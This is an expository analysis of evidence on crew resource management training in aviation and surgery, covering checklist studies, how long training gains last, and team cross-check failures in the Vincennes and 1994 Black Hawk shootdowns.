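Average attitude scores can also hide outliers. Helmreich and colleagues report that every airline has a few pilots who reject CRM, that any chief pilot can name them, and that remedial training has had little effect on them. If these pilots cause more than their share of accidents, the average attitude could improve a lot with little effect on safety.

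### The US Navy's evaluation

The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced CRM in the late 1980s and require every aviator to have classroom training and an assessed flight each year. O'Connor and colleagues' 2012 evaluation covered every level except behaviour, for which they had no data.

In 83% of 51,570 survey responses from 2000 to 2008, naval aviators agreed that their command's crew resource management (CRM) programme was helping to improve performance and safety. Respondents gave equally positive answers to 85% of all the survey's questions, which makes this result less impressive. Crews of fighters and other tactical jets were less enthusiastic at first, but their answers became more like those of other crews from 2003, after the Navy had adapted the training for them.

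On a short multiple-choice test, 172 aviators averaged 73%. Nearly half missed the question on situational awareness, and nearly half missed one on decision making. There were no scores from before training, so we don't know how much of this knowledge came from the course. In a questionnaire given to more than 500 aviators, attitudes towards communication and towards juniors who speak up were favourable. But the aviators tended to believe that they performed as well in an emergency as in normal conditions, though they recognised that other people did not. Aviators who believe this about themselves may see little need for a colleague to check their work.

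To evaluate results, O'Connor and colleagues examined 238 serious mishaps involving helicopters and tactical jets between fiscal years 1997 and 2007. Each had caused a death, a permanent total disability, the loss of the aircraft or more than $1 million in damage. About 69% involved at least one failure of CRM. The researchers simulated how much the yearly number of mishaps would vary by chance if the underlying rate never changed. For both types of aircraft, the actual variation was within the range expected by chance, whether they counted all mishaps or only those that involved a CRM failure.

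The mishap rate showed no clear change, but we can't tell from this result what the rate would have been without CRM, because crews already had the training when the period began. The Navy last revised the curriculum systematically in 1999. If the course had prevented half of all potential mishaps every year, the rate would have looked just as steady.

The numbers were also small, at about seven CRM-related helicopter mishaps a year. If that rate had halved midway through the period, this test would have had only about an even chance of detecting the drop, by a rough calculation.

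CRM failures were involved in 69% of mishaps in this study, compared with 45% for 1986–1990 and 56% for 1990–1996 in earlier studies. This doesn't necessarily mean that CRM failures became more common, because their share can also rise when other causes become less common. Suppose that 56 out of 100 mishaps involve a CRM failure and better engineering then prevents half of the other 44. CRM failures are now involved in 56 out of 78 mishaps, or 72%, although their number hasn't changed. Investigators who know more about CRM may also be quicker to identify CRM failures as a cause. O'Connor and colleagues add that new aircraft and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed how crews trained and flew.

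### Surgical checklists and team training

Surgery largely avoids the problem of rare events. If 1.5% of patients die after an operation, researchers can expect 350 deaths in about 23,000 operations, whereas the same number of events in aviation would take 350 million flights.

The best-known study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), tested a World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, four of them high-income. The checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the incision, for example, everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient and the procedure, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns. None of the hospitals had held formal team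 briefings before the study.

Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the study had no control group, so other changes at those hospitals could have contributed. There were also fairly few deaths, roughly 56 before and 32 after.

The checklist may not account for the whole reduction in deaths. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. If only those extra 23% of patients benefited, and they had average risks, preventing every death among them would have cut deaths by 23%, but deaths fell by 47%. Patients could also have benefited from one or two extra measures without receiving all six, and the briefings may have helped in ways that nobody measured,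 but the size of the effect is still a reason for caution.

The effect on deaths was clearest in the poorer hospitals, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the high-income hospitals it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, combined a procedure with CRM training. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that had not yet had it. Each trained hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They practised challenging one another over safety risks and learned to use a checklist to brief before each operation and debrief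 afterwards. Over the following year, staff had four coaching interviews by telephone.

During briefings, some teams discovered that the patient was taking a blood thinner or needed to be cleared by a heart specialist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the untrained hospitals. After adjusting for initial differences, Neily and colleagues estimated that deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the untrained ones.

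The 18% decline was statistically significant and the 7% decline was not, but this doesn't establish that the two differ. The ratio of the two results suggests that training lowered deaths by about 12%, with a confidence interval from roughly 25% lower to 4% higher. When the researchers compared hospitals with similar starting characteristics, the decline was about 50% greater with training, a significant difference. That 50% is relative to the decline without training, so it doesn't mean that deaths halved. If deaths fell by 7% in untrained hospitals, a decline 50% greater is about 10%, and training would account for only three or four percentage points.

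Neily and colleagues also found 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme. Hospitals that reported more briefings and debriefings also had fewer deaths. Both findings are what we would expect if the training worked. However, hospitals that hold more briefings may be better run in other ways, and nobody audited their reports.

The VHA did not assign hospitals at random. Regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were, so the most willing may have gone first. The researchers also followed all the untrained hospitals from 2006 to 2007, but 32 of the trained ones from 2007 to 2008. If surgical safety improved faster in 2008, the training would look more effective than it was. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) later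 reported that complications had fallen too, but it used data from the same study, so it is not independent confirmation.

### The Ontario study

By then, the WHO checklist had spread quickly. The UK's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks of the 2009 study, and Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist and one after.

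| | WHO study | Veterans' hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Checklist, with lectures and site visits | Team training, briefings and a year of coaching | Checklist, with public reporting |
| Hospitals | 8 | 74 trained, 34 untrained | 101 |
| Operations analysed | 7,688 | 182,409 | 215,711 |
| Deaths per 1,000, before and after | 15 and 8 | Trained: 17 and 14; untrained: 15 and 14 | 7.1 and 6.5 |
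| Control group | None | Not randomised | None |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, and complications barely changed (3.86% before and 3.82% after). Many of the operations were minor, but healthier patients don't explain the result, because it was similar among emergency patients, whose death rate went from 4.51% to 4.12%.

Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce two or three in each direction. A hospital that happened to improve could publish a before-and-after study crediting the checklist, while one that got worse might publish nothing. Urbach and colleagues suspected that this kind of selection had made checklists look more effective than they are.

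### Why the surgical studies disagree

The results differ less than they first appear to. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. That interval rules out anything like the halving in the WHO study, but not a useful benefit. The 9% fall is very close to the 12% that the veterans' hospitals gained relative to untrained ones. However, Ontario had no comparison group, so its figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the checklist. The WHO study's high-income hospitals don't clearly contradict Ontario, because they had too few deaths for a precise estimate.

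The missing control groups are a bigger problem for the WHO study than for Ontario's. Surgery tends to become safer over time, which would make a useless checklist look effective but would not hide the benefits of a good one. Staff at the WHO hospitals also knew that researchers were collecting data on their work, and people often perform better when observed. Before introducing the checklist, the researchers had told each local team about the deficiencies they found at its hospital, and staff may have responded to that information as well as to the checklist.

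Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist on paper more than in practice. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody outside each hospital verified this, and a nurse can tick the box for a briefing even if nobody listened. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial that accompanied the study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* includes his comments.

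Evidence from a Dutch hospital seems to support this explanation. Urbach and colleagues report that staff there completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. The death rate fell among patients with a complete checklist, but not among those with a partial one or none. However, a patient who arrives bleeding to death is more likely to die and less likely to get a full checklist, so this comparison exaggerates the benefit of completing it.

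Training may also matter. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks that followed the patient from admission to discharge. Ontario required no formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used a special intervention or educational programme. The VHA closed its operating rooms for a day of training and followed up for a year. Perhaps a procedure works better when people have practised speaking up, as CRM's supporters would expect. But the VHA introduced training and briefings together, so researchers can't separate their effects. To do that, they would have to give some hospitals the checklist alone and others the checklist with training.

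In 2014, Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had shown a surgical checklist to be effective, although it would be feasible to randomise whole hospitals. The VHA came close to doing this when it trained its hospitals in stages over two years. If it had drawn lots for the order, the later hospitals would have been a randomised control group and still received the training.

The same design could address O'Connor and colleagues' concern that it would be unethical to leave some naval squadrons without CRM. The Navy could introduce a revised course to squadrons in random order while the rest continued with the current one. Mishaps would still be too rare to compare, but observers could compare the crews' behavior using line audits.

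## Follow-up studies of how long training gains last

Many evaluations of CRM end when the course does. A pilot may not need what it taught until years later, so airlines need to know how much of the gain is left by then. Researchers can work this out if they measure people three times: before the course, soon after it and much later. The share of the gain that remains is

(later score − first score) ÷ (score just after the course − first score)

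Follow-up studies can seem to disagree about whether training gains last when they have only measured change from different starting points. Suppose pilots average 60 out of 100 on a questionnaire before a course, 80 just after it and 70 three years later, so that they keep half of their gain. Researchers who skipped the survey just after the course would correctly report a lasting improvement of ten points, while those who skipped the survey before it would correctly report a decline of ten points.

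### Slipping attitudes at two airlines

At an industry workshop in 1995, Helmreich and Taggart reported on pilots at two major US airlines who had answered a questionnaire before their first CRM course, after it, and again in 1994. The pilots' acceptance of CRM's basic concepts had declined even with recurrent training (training repeated at set intervals), which Helmreich and colleagues call disturbing.

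The questionnaire scored attitudes toward communication and coordination, the responsibilities of command, and the effects of stress, each from 0 to 100. Neither airline's course emphasized stress much, and the stress scores stayed fairly flat throughout. This makes it more likely that the courses caused the initial rise in the other scores. It is also weak evidence that pilots had not simply become unhappy with their airline by 1994, since that might have lowered all three scores.

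The survey measured attitudes rather than errors. Pilots may still call out altitudes from habit after losing their enthusiasm for CRM, or forget to despite being keen on it. Helmreich and colleagues accept that attitudes predict behaviour imperfectly, but think pilots who reject CRM are unlikely to practise it.

They also chart the averages without giving the size of the decline, and do not report how many pilots answered or whether the same pilots answered each time. If an airline hired many pilots between the surveys, the 1994 average would partly reflect people who took a later version of the course. Pilots who have just finished a seminar also know which answers their instructors hope for. Some of the initial rise may therefore have been politeness, and losing that would do no harm. Finally, there was no comparison group of pilots without refreshers, so recurrent training may have slowed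 the decline without stopping it.

### Why acceptance might decline

Helmreich and colleagues say they are speculating about the causes. They suggest that managers may have given CRM too little support and that check pilots, who fly with crews to assess them, may not have reinforced it. If a check pilot always comments on the landing and never on the briefing, crews will conclude that the briefing is optional. This explanation is plausible, but Helmreich and colleagues do not compare airlines where support was strong with airlines where it was weak.

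Continental Airlines later tried to fix this problem by training its instructors and evaluators to recognise and reinforce good error management. At the same time, it gave all its pilots a new basic course that presented CRM as a way to manage error. Even if attitudes at Continental held up better, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

Another possible cause is that airlines diluted the content when they extended CRM to cabin crew and other staff. A course that suits everybody may be too general to change what a pilot does. The timing is consistent with a decline by 1994, but so are many other explanations. Helmreich and colleagues still strongly favour joint training and object only to the loss of detail.

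The explanation with the most evidence is that crews had forgotten what CRM was for, but the only evidence is informal interviews in which crews typically described it as a way to work together better. They had perhaps forgotten because they could complete CRM checklist items without knowing their purpose. However, a pilot who gives that answer may catch as many errors as one who gives the official aim, and nobody had asked crews the same question before the checklists changed. Helmreich and colleagues don't want to abandon procedures, because they think procedures can help make CRM part of an airline's culture.

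### Training that never took hold

A low score several years after a course can come from a pilot who never accepted the training, rather than from a gain that faded. Helmreich and Wilhelm (1991) found a "boomerang effect" in which some participants left CRM courses with worse attitudes than they had at the start. Personality and seminar group dynamics strongly influenced who reacted this way. A refresher can't restore a gain that these pilots never made, and it might annoy them further.

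Even a few captains who reject CRM could affect many colleagues. If 5% of captains reject it, a first officer who flies with 20 different captains in a year has about a 64% chance of flying with at least one of them. One bad experience of speaking up may be enough to make that first officer hesitate with the next captain.

Other pilots approve of CRM but don't use all of it at work. Line audits found that some of them didn't verify changes to the flight computer. One audit cannot show whether they stopped after a few months or never started. To find out, an airline would have to observe crews soon after the course and again a year or more later. Tests at the end of a course cannot replace these observations. *CRM and "The Emperor's New Clothes"* questions whether the usual written exam and simulator flight validly measure how much crews have changed their behaviour.

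A course can also fail because it was designed for a different organisation. Helmreich and colleagues report that even within the United States, courses that airlines bought from other organisations had less impact than courses made for their own pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation (1997) reports that the FAA gave its flight-inspection pilots a course developed by United Airlines. The course introduced the principles of CRM but did not fit their work.

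Exported courses did much worse. Helmreich and colleagues explain this with three dimensions of national culture from the Dutch scientist Geert Hofstede. In cultures with high *power distance*, people stress leaders' absolute authority, so a junior pilot may think it disrespectful to question the captain. *Collectivist* cultures put the group's goals first, and their pilots may readily accept teamwork training. People in cultures with high *uncertainty avoidance* want clear rules, and may prefer CRM as a list of required behaviours.

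Many cultures with high power distance are also collectivist, so one part of a course could succeed in a country where another part fails. American pilots, who come from an individualist culture with low uncertainty avoidance, may resist teamwork and skip checklists. National culture also seems to affect how pilots use automation. In a multinational survey, pilots from cultures with high power distance or high uncertainty avoidance were more likely to use it without question, while others were more willing to switch it off. A course about automation bias may therefore need to emphasize different things at different airlines.

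Helmreich and colleagues give no before-and-after scores for exported courses, and a national average is a poor guide to any one pilot. *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, also discusses the influence of pilots' professional and airline cultures alongside their national ones. Some airlines have adapted their courses; Malaysian Airlines, for example, made national culture one of the subjects of its CRM programme.

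### Follow-ups in health care

There are more follow-up studies from hospitals, although most of these, too, measured opinions. In *A human factors intervention in a hospital*, Aaberg, Hall-Lord and colleagues (2021) surveyed staff on a Norwegian surgical ward 6 and 12 months after the start of TeamSTEPPS, a programme that teaches communication, leadership, mutual support and monitoring. They compared their results with earlier studies by Schwartz and colleagues and by Thomas and Galla.

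The review *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting* covers seven studies that combined teaching with practical activities. Only two of them, by Meyer and colleagues and by Bleakley and colleagues, reported long-term effects. *The impact of a training programme incorporating the conceptual framework* describes a trial that trained staff from different professions in Rwandan hospitals to work together. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students* describes a shorter study by Chan and colleagues, in which all students had lessons on severe bleeding after childbirth and one group also had CRM simulation training.

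| Study | Follow-up | Measure | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaberg and colleagues | 6 and 12 months | Staff's ratings of safety culture | 55% and 72% of the six-month gain on two scales |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 6 and 12 months | Staff's ratings of safety culture | Some improvement at 12 months, but less than at 6 |
| Thomas and Galla | 2 years | Staff's ratings of safety culture | Improvement on three scales |
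| Meyer and colleagues | 12 months | Team performance and speed of care | Both still better than before |
| Bleakley and colleagues | 4 years | Ratings of teamwork climate | Scores rose gradually throughout |
| Rwandan trial | 4 and 6 months | How fully staff reported on patients | Gains faded at different rates in the two trained hospitals |
| Chan and colleagues | 8 weeks | Students' confidence in teamwork | Lead over the comparison group significant only at 8 weeks |

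The percentages for the Norwegian ward come from applying the formula above to Aaberg and colleagues' estimates. On a five-point scale, staff ratings of how well the ward learned and improved were 0.33 points above the starting level at six months and 0.18 above it at twelve. Ratings of how freely people could speak up were 0.29 and then 0.21 points above it. The percentages are very uncertain because neither twelve-month gain was statistically significant. They also leave out any loss in the first six months after the course, before the first follow-up.

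Aaberg and colleagues conclude that the programme had an effect after 12 months, and other results from the same ward support this conclusion. Among the 25 people who answered both the first and last surveys, ratings of how well staff monitored the situation rose from 3.70 to 4.06. Ratings of communication and mutual support also improved significantly. None of these three ratings had improved significantly at six months.

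However, the ward kept adding to the training after the initial six-hour course. Over the following year, a team led by the ward's managers introduced ten new practices, about half of them in the last six months. One was a rule that anyone whose safety concern is ignored must raise it at least twice. Nurses had 75-minute refreshers after 5 and 11 months. The doctors had 20 minutes at the first refresher and were too busy for the second. A ward that keeps training should do better than one that trains once, so we can't tell from this study how long the gains from the original six hours would have lasted on their own.

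The study had no control ward, and other things changed that year. Sick leave among the nursing staff fell from 13.2% to 5.1% in the first six months. Nurses with fewer absent colleagues might well give teamwork a higher score, or better teamwork may have made them less likely to call in sick. Two of the significant results also appear to contain a misprint, because the reported test statistics are too small for the reported p-values.

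The Rwandan trial had controls, but it compared only two hospitals with training and two without. One control hospital performed significantly better than the other, so differences between hospitals could easily hide an effect of training or be mistaken for one. One trained hospital continued to improve until the fourth month, possibly because of a follow-up session at two months. The researchers concluded that training alone was not enough to maintain better behaviour. They suspected that management support, workload and morale also mattered. Helmreich and colleagues suspected similar factors at the airlines, but neither group measured them.

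Dropout is a problem for all such studies. On the Norwegian ward, 35 of the 43 staff answered the first survey, and 25 of those 35, including only four doctors, answered again a year later. If people who found a course useless ignore the follow-up questionnaire, the course's benefits will seem to last longer than they do.

A randomised trial can have the same problem. Clay-Williams, in *Multidisciplinary crew resource management (CRM) in health care*, randomly assigned 157 Australian clinicians to classroom training, simulation, both or neither, but only about 60 completed the assessments afterwards. With more than half of the participants missing, the groups may no longer have been comparable, despite the random assignment.

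Better measures would also help. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) blamed the inconclusive evidence in health care on weak study designs and too little direct observation. They designed a trial in intensive care that would compare trained units with similar untrained ones after a year.

### What might make the gains last

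Skills seem to last longer than facts. de Galan, in *Flightcrew Crew Resource Management training*, cites a meta-analysis of 117 studies of behaviour modelling, in which trainees watch someone demonstrate a skill, practise it and get feedback. Trainees' skills stayed the same or improved over time, while their factual knowledge declined. If CRM training works the same way, a pilot may forget the definition of situational awareness but keep reading flight computer entries aloud.

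This favours practice over lectures, but the direct evidence from CRM is mixed. De Galan added behaviour modelling to some of KLM's classroom courses, with 68 pilots in all. Pilots improved in both versions, and the new one was not significantly better at the end of the course, though any advantage in retention would have appeared only later. Clay-Williams's clinicians improved in knowledge and self-rated teamwork after classroom training alone, but not after classroom training followed by simulation. With about 60 people in four groups, this odd result may be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that adding a simulator always helps.

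Some effects may grow after the course. Taylor and Robertson (1995) studied CRM training in airline maintenance and recorded performance for about 30 months after the training began. Performance was most closely related to the attitudes staff reported 2 and 12 months after the training, especially at two months. They concluded that the new behaviours consolidate in the first few months. The relationship could also arise because well-run departments have both better attitudes and better performance. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a questionnaire given at the end of a course. Kirkpatrick likewise advised evaluators to wait two or three months before judging whether behaviour had changed, so that trainees had time to try things out at work.

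Refresher training is the obvious remedy when gains fade, and airlines use it far more than hospitals do. According to de Galan, KLM's pilots begin with a three-day course. Twice a year they spend about half an hour on CRM in a briefing, then practise those topics in the simulator. Every three years they also have about two hours of CRM in a one-day safety course, which brings the teaching to about five hours every three years, plus the simulator practice. In contrast, Gross, Rusin and colleagues (2019), in *Crew resource management training in healthcare*, reviewed 61 CRM programmes and found that most lasted a single day or half a day.

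The best interval between training sessions is unknown. Schwartz and colleagues thought that the decline between 6 and 12 months in their hospitals showed a need for early refreshers. The Rwandan hospitals held a follow-up session after two months, and the Norwegian ward held one after five months, but none of these researchers compared one interval with another. An airline with thousands of pilots could easily do so by giving half of them their next CRM session after six months and the other half after twelve, then comparing how the two groups perform at the start of that session.

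Feedback from line audits might also help training gains last. Helmreich and colleagues added errors to the form that observers use on ordinary flights. In early trials at one US airline, observers could readily see which errors crews had avoided, caught in time or contained. They also saw errors that crews never noticed or made worse. If an airline repeated such audits every year, it could track the share of errors that crews catch and learn much more about safety than it would from a questionnaire. Helmreich and colleagues expected this feedback to reinforce good habits, but they did not test whether it did.

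### How airlines teach CRM now

Helmreich and Taggart's pilots took courses that may have been quite different from today's. In their review of May 2026, Pollitt and colleagues report complaints that CRM has become a box-ticking exercise, with airlines using passive classes or e-learning to comply with regulations. Instructors reuse old presentations, and trainees get little chance to practise or reflect. Trainees also take e-learning alone, although airlines created CRM to improve how people work together. Forrest wrote in *What Happened to Crew Resource Management?* (2018) that even the term CRM was falling out of use among pilots.

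Pollitt and colleagues attribute part of the problem to regulation. After serious accidents, regulators have tended to add topics without rethinking the aims of the training. In 2015, for example, European rules added resilience and the management of startle and surprise. The official guidance lists many topics but gives little detail on what to teach under each one. An airline with the time and expertise can therefore adapt the course to its own pilots, but at many airlines, pilots develop the course without help from psychologists or training specialists. Small operators can hire outside trainers, whom the regulator does not oversee directly.

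Airlines have also improved their training in other ways. They now assess communication, leadership and decision making alongside technical flying, and some choose scenarios using data from line audits and incident reports. A crew that rehearses the same engine failure every year may remember only that drill, and Pollitt and colleagues also cite research in which varied and unpredictable scenarios prepared pilots for unexpected events better than fixed ones did.

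Pollitt and colleagues are airline captains, CRM trainers and researchers, so they know the training well. But they chose their sources by judgement rather than by a fixed search, and much of their evidence for falling quality is industry opinion. They cite no measurements showing that CRM skills fade faster after e-learning than after a seminar. A survey in which cabin crew asked for more practical training measured their preferences rather than how much they remembered.

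They say that recent studies of CRM's effectiveness are lacking, despite earlier reviewers' calls for more rigorous evaluation. The two large reviews they cite date from 2006 and 2008. Much of the evidence that CRM changes attitudes and behaviour therefore comes from courses that airlines may no longer teach in the same way. If an airline has replaced a three-day seminar with an online module, it can learn little about the new course from the old results.

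Pollitt and colleagues want evaluators to look at behaviour, operations and longer-term outcomes as well as trainees' satisfaction. Airlines whose pilots return to the simulator every six months could start cheaply by having instructors score the first scenario before they brief the crew on that session's CRM topics, and compare the result with the crew's score at the end of the previous session. Airlines would still need line audits to find out whether crews do the same on ordinary flights.

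## Accident investigations of teams whose cross-checks failed

Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct, almost second by second, how a cross-check failed in the minutes before a disaster, because ships and aircraft record what their instruments showed and often what people said. Surveys and simulator scores can't show this. Investigators have reconstructed several accidents in which more than one person could have caught a mistake and nobody did.

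### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport. Seven minutes later, the ship's crew shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar, shows their speed, course and altitude on the crew's consoles, and records the data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's testimony. The airliner stayed inside its air corridor and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

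The crew's first error was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft carry equipment that answers electronic queries with a code, and the ship's identification supervisor briefly received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner wasn't sending it. He had aimed his query at the Bandar Abbas area, and the equipment did not automatically follow a moving target, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another crew member put that label on the large screens. One officer suggested the aircraft could be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

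The second error came when the aircraft was within about 15 miles. A petty officer who relayed information about aircraft began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated the report whenever the circuit was free, so that the commanders would not forget the aircraft while they dealt with the gunboats, and by the end he was shouting.

The captain's air warfare adviser passed him these reports as fact without looking at his own console, where the correct altitude was available. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large screens he used could not show altitude. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He decided to fire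 20 to 30 seconds after he was first told that it was descending.

Other members of the crew had already read out the correct altitude in radio warnings to the aircraft, first as 4,000 feet and two minutes later as 7,000 feet. Anyone who had compared the two warnings would have known that the aircraft was climbing, at least until the second one.

### How a false belief spreads through a team

Three other people on watch supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached this conclusion independently. If all three heard the same voice on the same circuit, their agreement added no evidence. In that case the team had a *shared false belief*, in which each member is confident partly because others are, though those others have no better evidence. This is an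 extreme case of correlated errors, and a vote would have confirmed the mistake.

Medical experts who examined the testimony suggested that "scenario fulfillment" explained the petty officer's reports. Someone who is tired, under stress and sure that he is facing an attack may reject information that doesn't fit, or misread it so that it does. This is plausible but hard to test afterwards. Some later analysts have suggested a more mundane explanation, that a crew member entered the airliner's old track number and read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight, and a British warship later used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. If so, the crew needed a clearer numbering system as much as better teamwork.

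Operators on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, could have provided a nearly independent check. They saw on their own equipment that the airliner was climbing, and one of them judged that it was carrying pilgrims for the Haj. A colleague recalled that the two of them told the officer directing their ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The regional command could also have intervened when Vincennes asked it to agree to the engagement, but it had no time to verify the ship's report, so its agreement rested on the same mistaken identification.

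Before the battle, the captain had also moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside his own, leaving a less experienced officer to coordinate the air-defence consoles. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that this removed a double check on reports from the consoles, although he thought the captain could not reasonably have foreseen this effect.

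Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield, had not answered the warnings and was low enough to attack anyway. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own chain of command, so how far they excused it should be read with some caution.

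Crowe also wrote that a crew in battle cannot double-check every piece of data, which is surely true, but this crew only needed to check one number. He recommended that a senior officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the assessment of the situation just before the captain fires, and that the large screens show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

The false belief persisted after the battle. The ship's report to headquarters contradicted its own tapes about the aircraft's altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

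### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. Each day, fighters searched the zone before other aircraft were supposed to enter, while the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft monitored the zone and directed traffic from Turkish airspace. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

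*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviews the Air Force's investigation and corrects parts of it. Several people had a chance to stop the attack.

| Who | What they knew or saw | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| AWACS controllers | The Black Hawks had entered the zone, and the radar aircraft was receiving friendly identification signals | They did not tell the fighters, who twice reported unknown contacts |
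| Airborne commander | The fighters were going to identify the contacts by eye | He did not expect them to fire so soon |
| Lead F-15 pilot | The helicopters, for three or four seconds | He mistook Black Hawks with external fuel tanks for armed Hinds |
| Second F-15 pilot | The helicopters, for two or three seconds and from further away | He did not say that he could not identify them |
| Black Hawk crews | Their own identity | They were on a different radio frequency |

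These five checks were far from independent. The controllers had information that everyone else lacked, and when they didn't pass it on, the fighter pilots had to rely on their electronic queries and a few seconds' view. The day's flight schedule didn't help, because it gave only "as required" for the helicopters' flying times.

The fighters' electronic queries should have been another safeguard. The lead pilot first reported a friendly reply to one query, then told the accident board that it had lasted only a second and that he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. The board's president blamed the lack of a reply to another query on the Black Hawks, which were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. But a later Air Force analysis found that, on some of the settings the pilot described, he should have received a reply whatever code they used, and nobody has established why he didn't.

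The two fighter pilots never obtained a clear second identification of the helicopters, although their exchange resembled a proper challenge and response. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The accident board concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably have taken this as confirmation that they were Iraqi. A later investigating officer thought it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman replied, in which case the reply could hardly have influenced the decision. A rule requiring the wingman to name the type of helicopter he saw, or say "unable to identify", would have made the lack of a second identification obvious.

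### Who was supposed to stop it?

The orders required fighter pilots to report to the airborne commander, an officer aboard the AWACS, when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. These pilots did not, but the accident board left this out of its report because the commander already knew about the interception and the pilots had reason to think he was listening. He was listening, but he did not intervene because he didn't think they had committed to an attack. He was considering whether the helicopters were bait for an Iraqi trap.

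This is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people feel less need to act because somebody else could. The psychologists Darley and Latané demonstrated it in 1968, in an experiment in which students heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Diffusion of responsibility resembles social loafing, but it affects whether people step in rather than how hard they work at a task. The students were strangers with no assigned duties, whereas the officers over Iraq had written ones, so the experiment can only suggest what may have happened among the officers.

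The accident board quoted a former commander who said that the airborne commander had no authority to make decisions, but GAO found that this was wrong. About a week before the accident, another officer in the same role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. They ignored him at first, and that evening several F-15 pilots questioned whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations backed him and told the F-15 unit's representative that the airborne commander's word was final. The airborne commander therefore had the authority, but using it meant annoying the pilots.

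There was also no need to hurry. The helicopters posed no threat to the fighters, and the official directing the day's flights said the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters inside the zone. The task force commander suspected that the pilots rushed because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later. The two fighter communities were rivals, and F-16s had made the operation's only previous shootdown. But the lead pilot said he limited his time at low altitude because he was worried about ground fire, hitting the ground and other aircraft.

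Reporting to the airborne commander would have slowed things down, which was the purpose of the rule. But GAO found it hard to say whether reporting would have changed the outcome. The commander might have asked the controllers what was in the area, or he might have assumed, as the pilots did, that the contacts were hostile.

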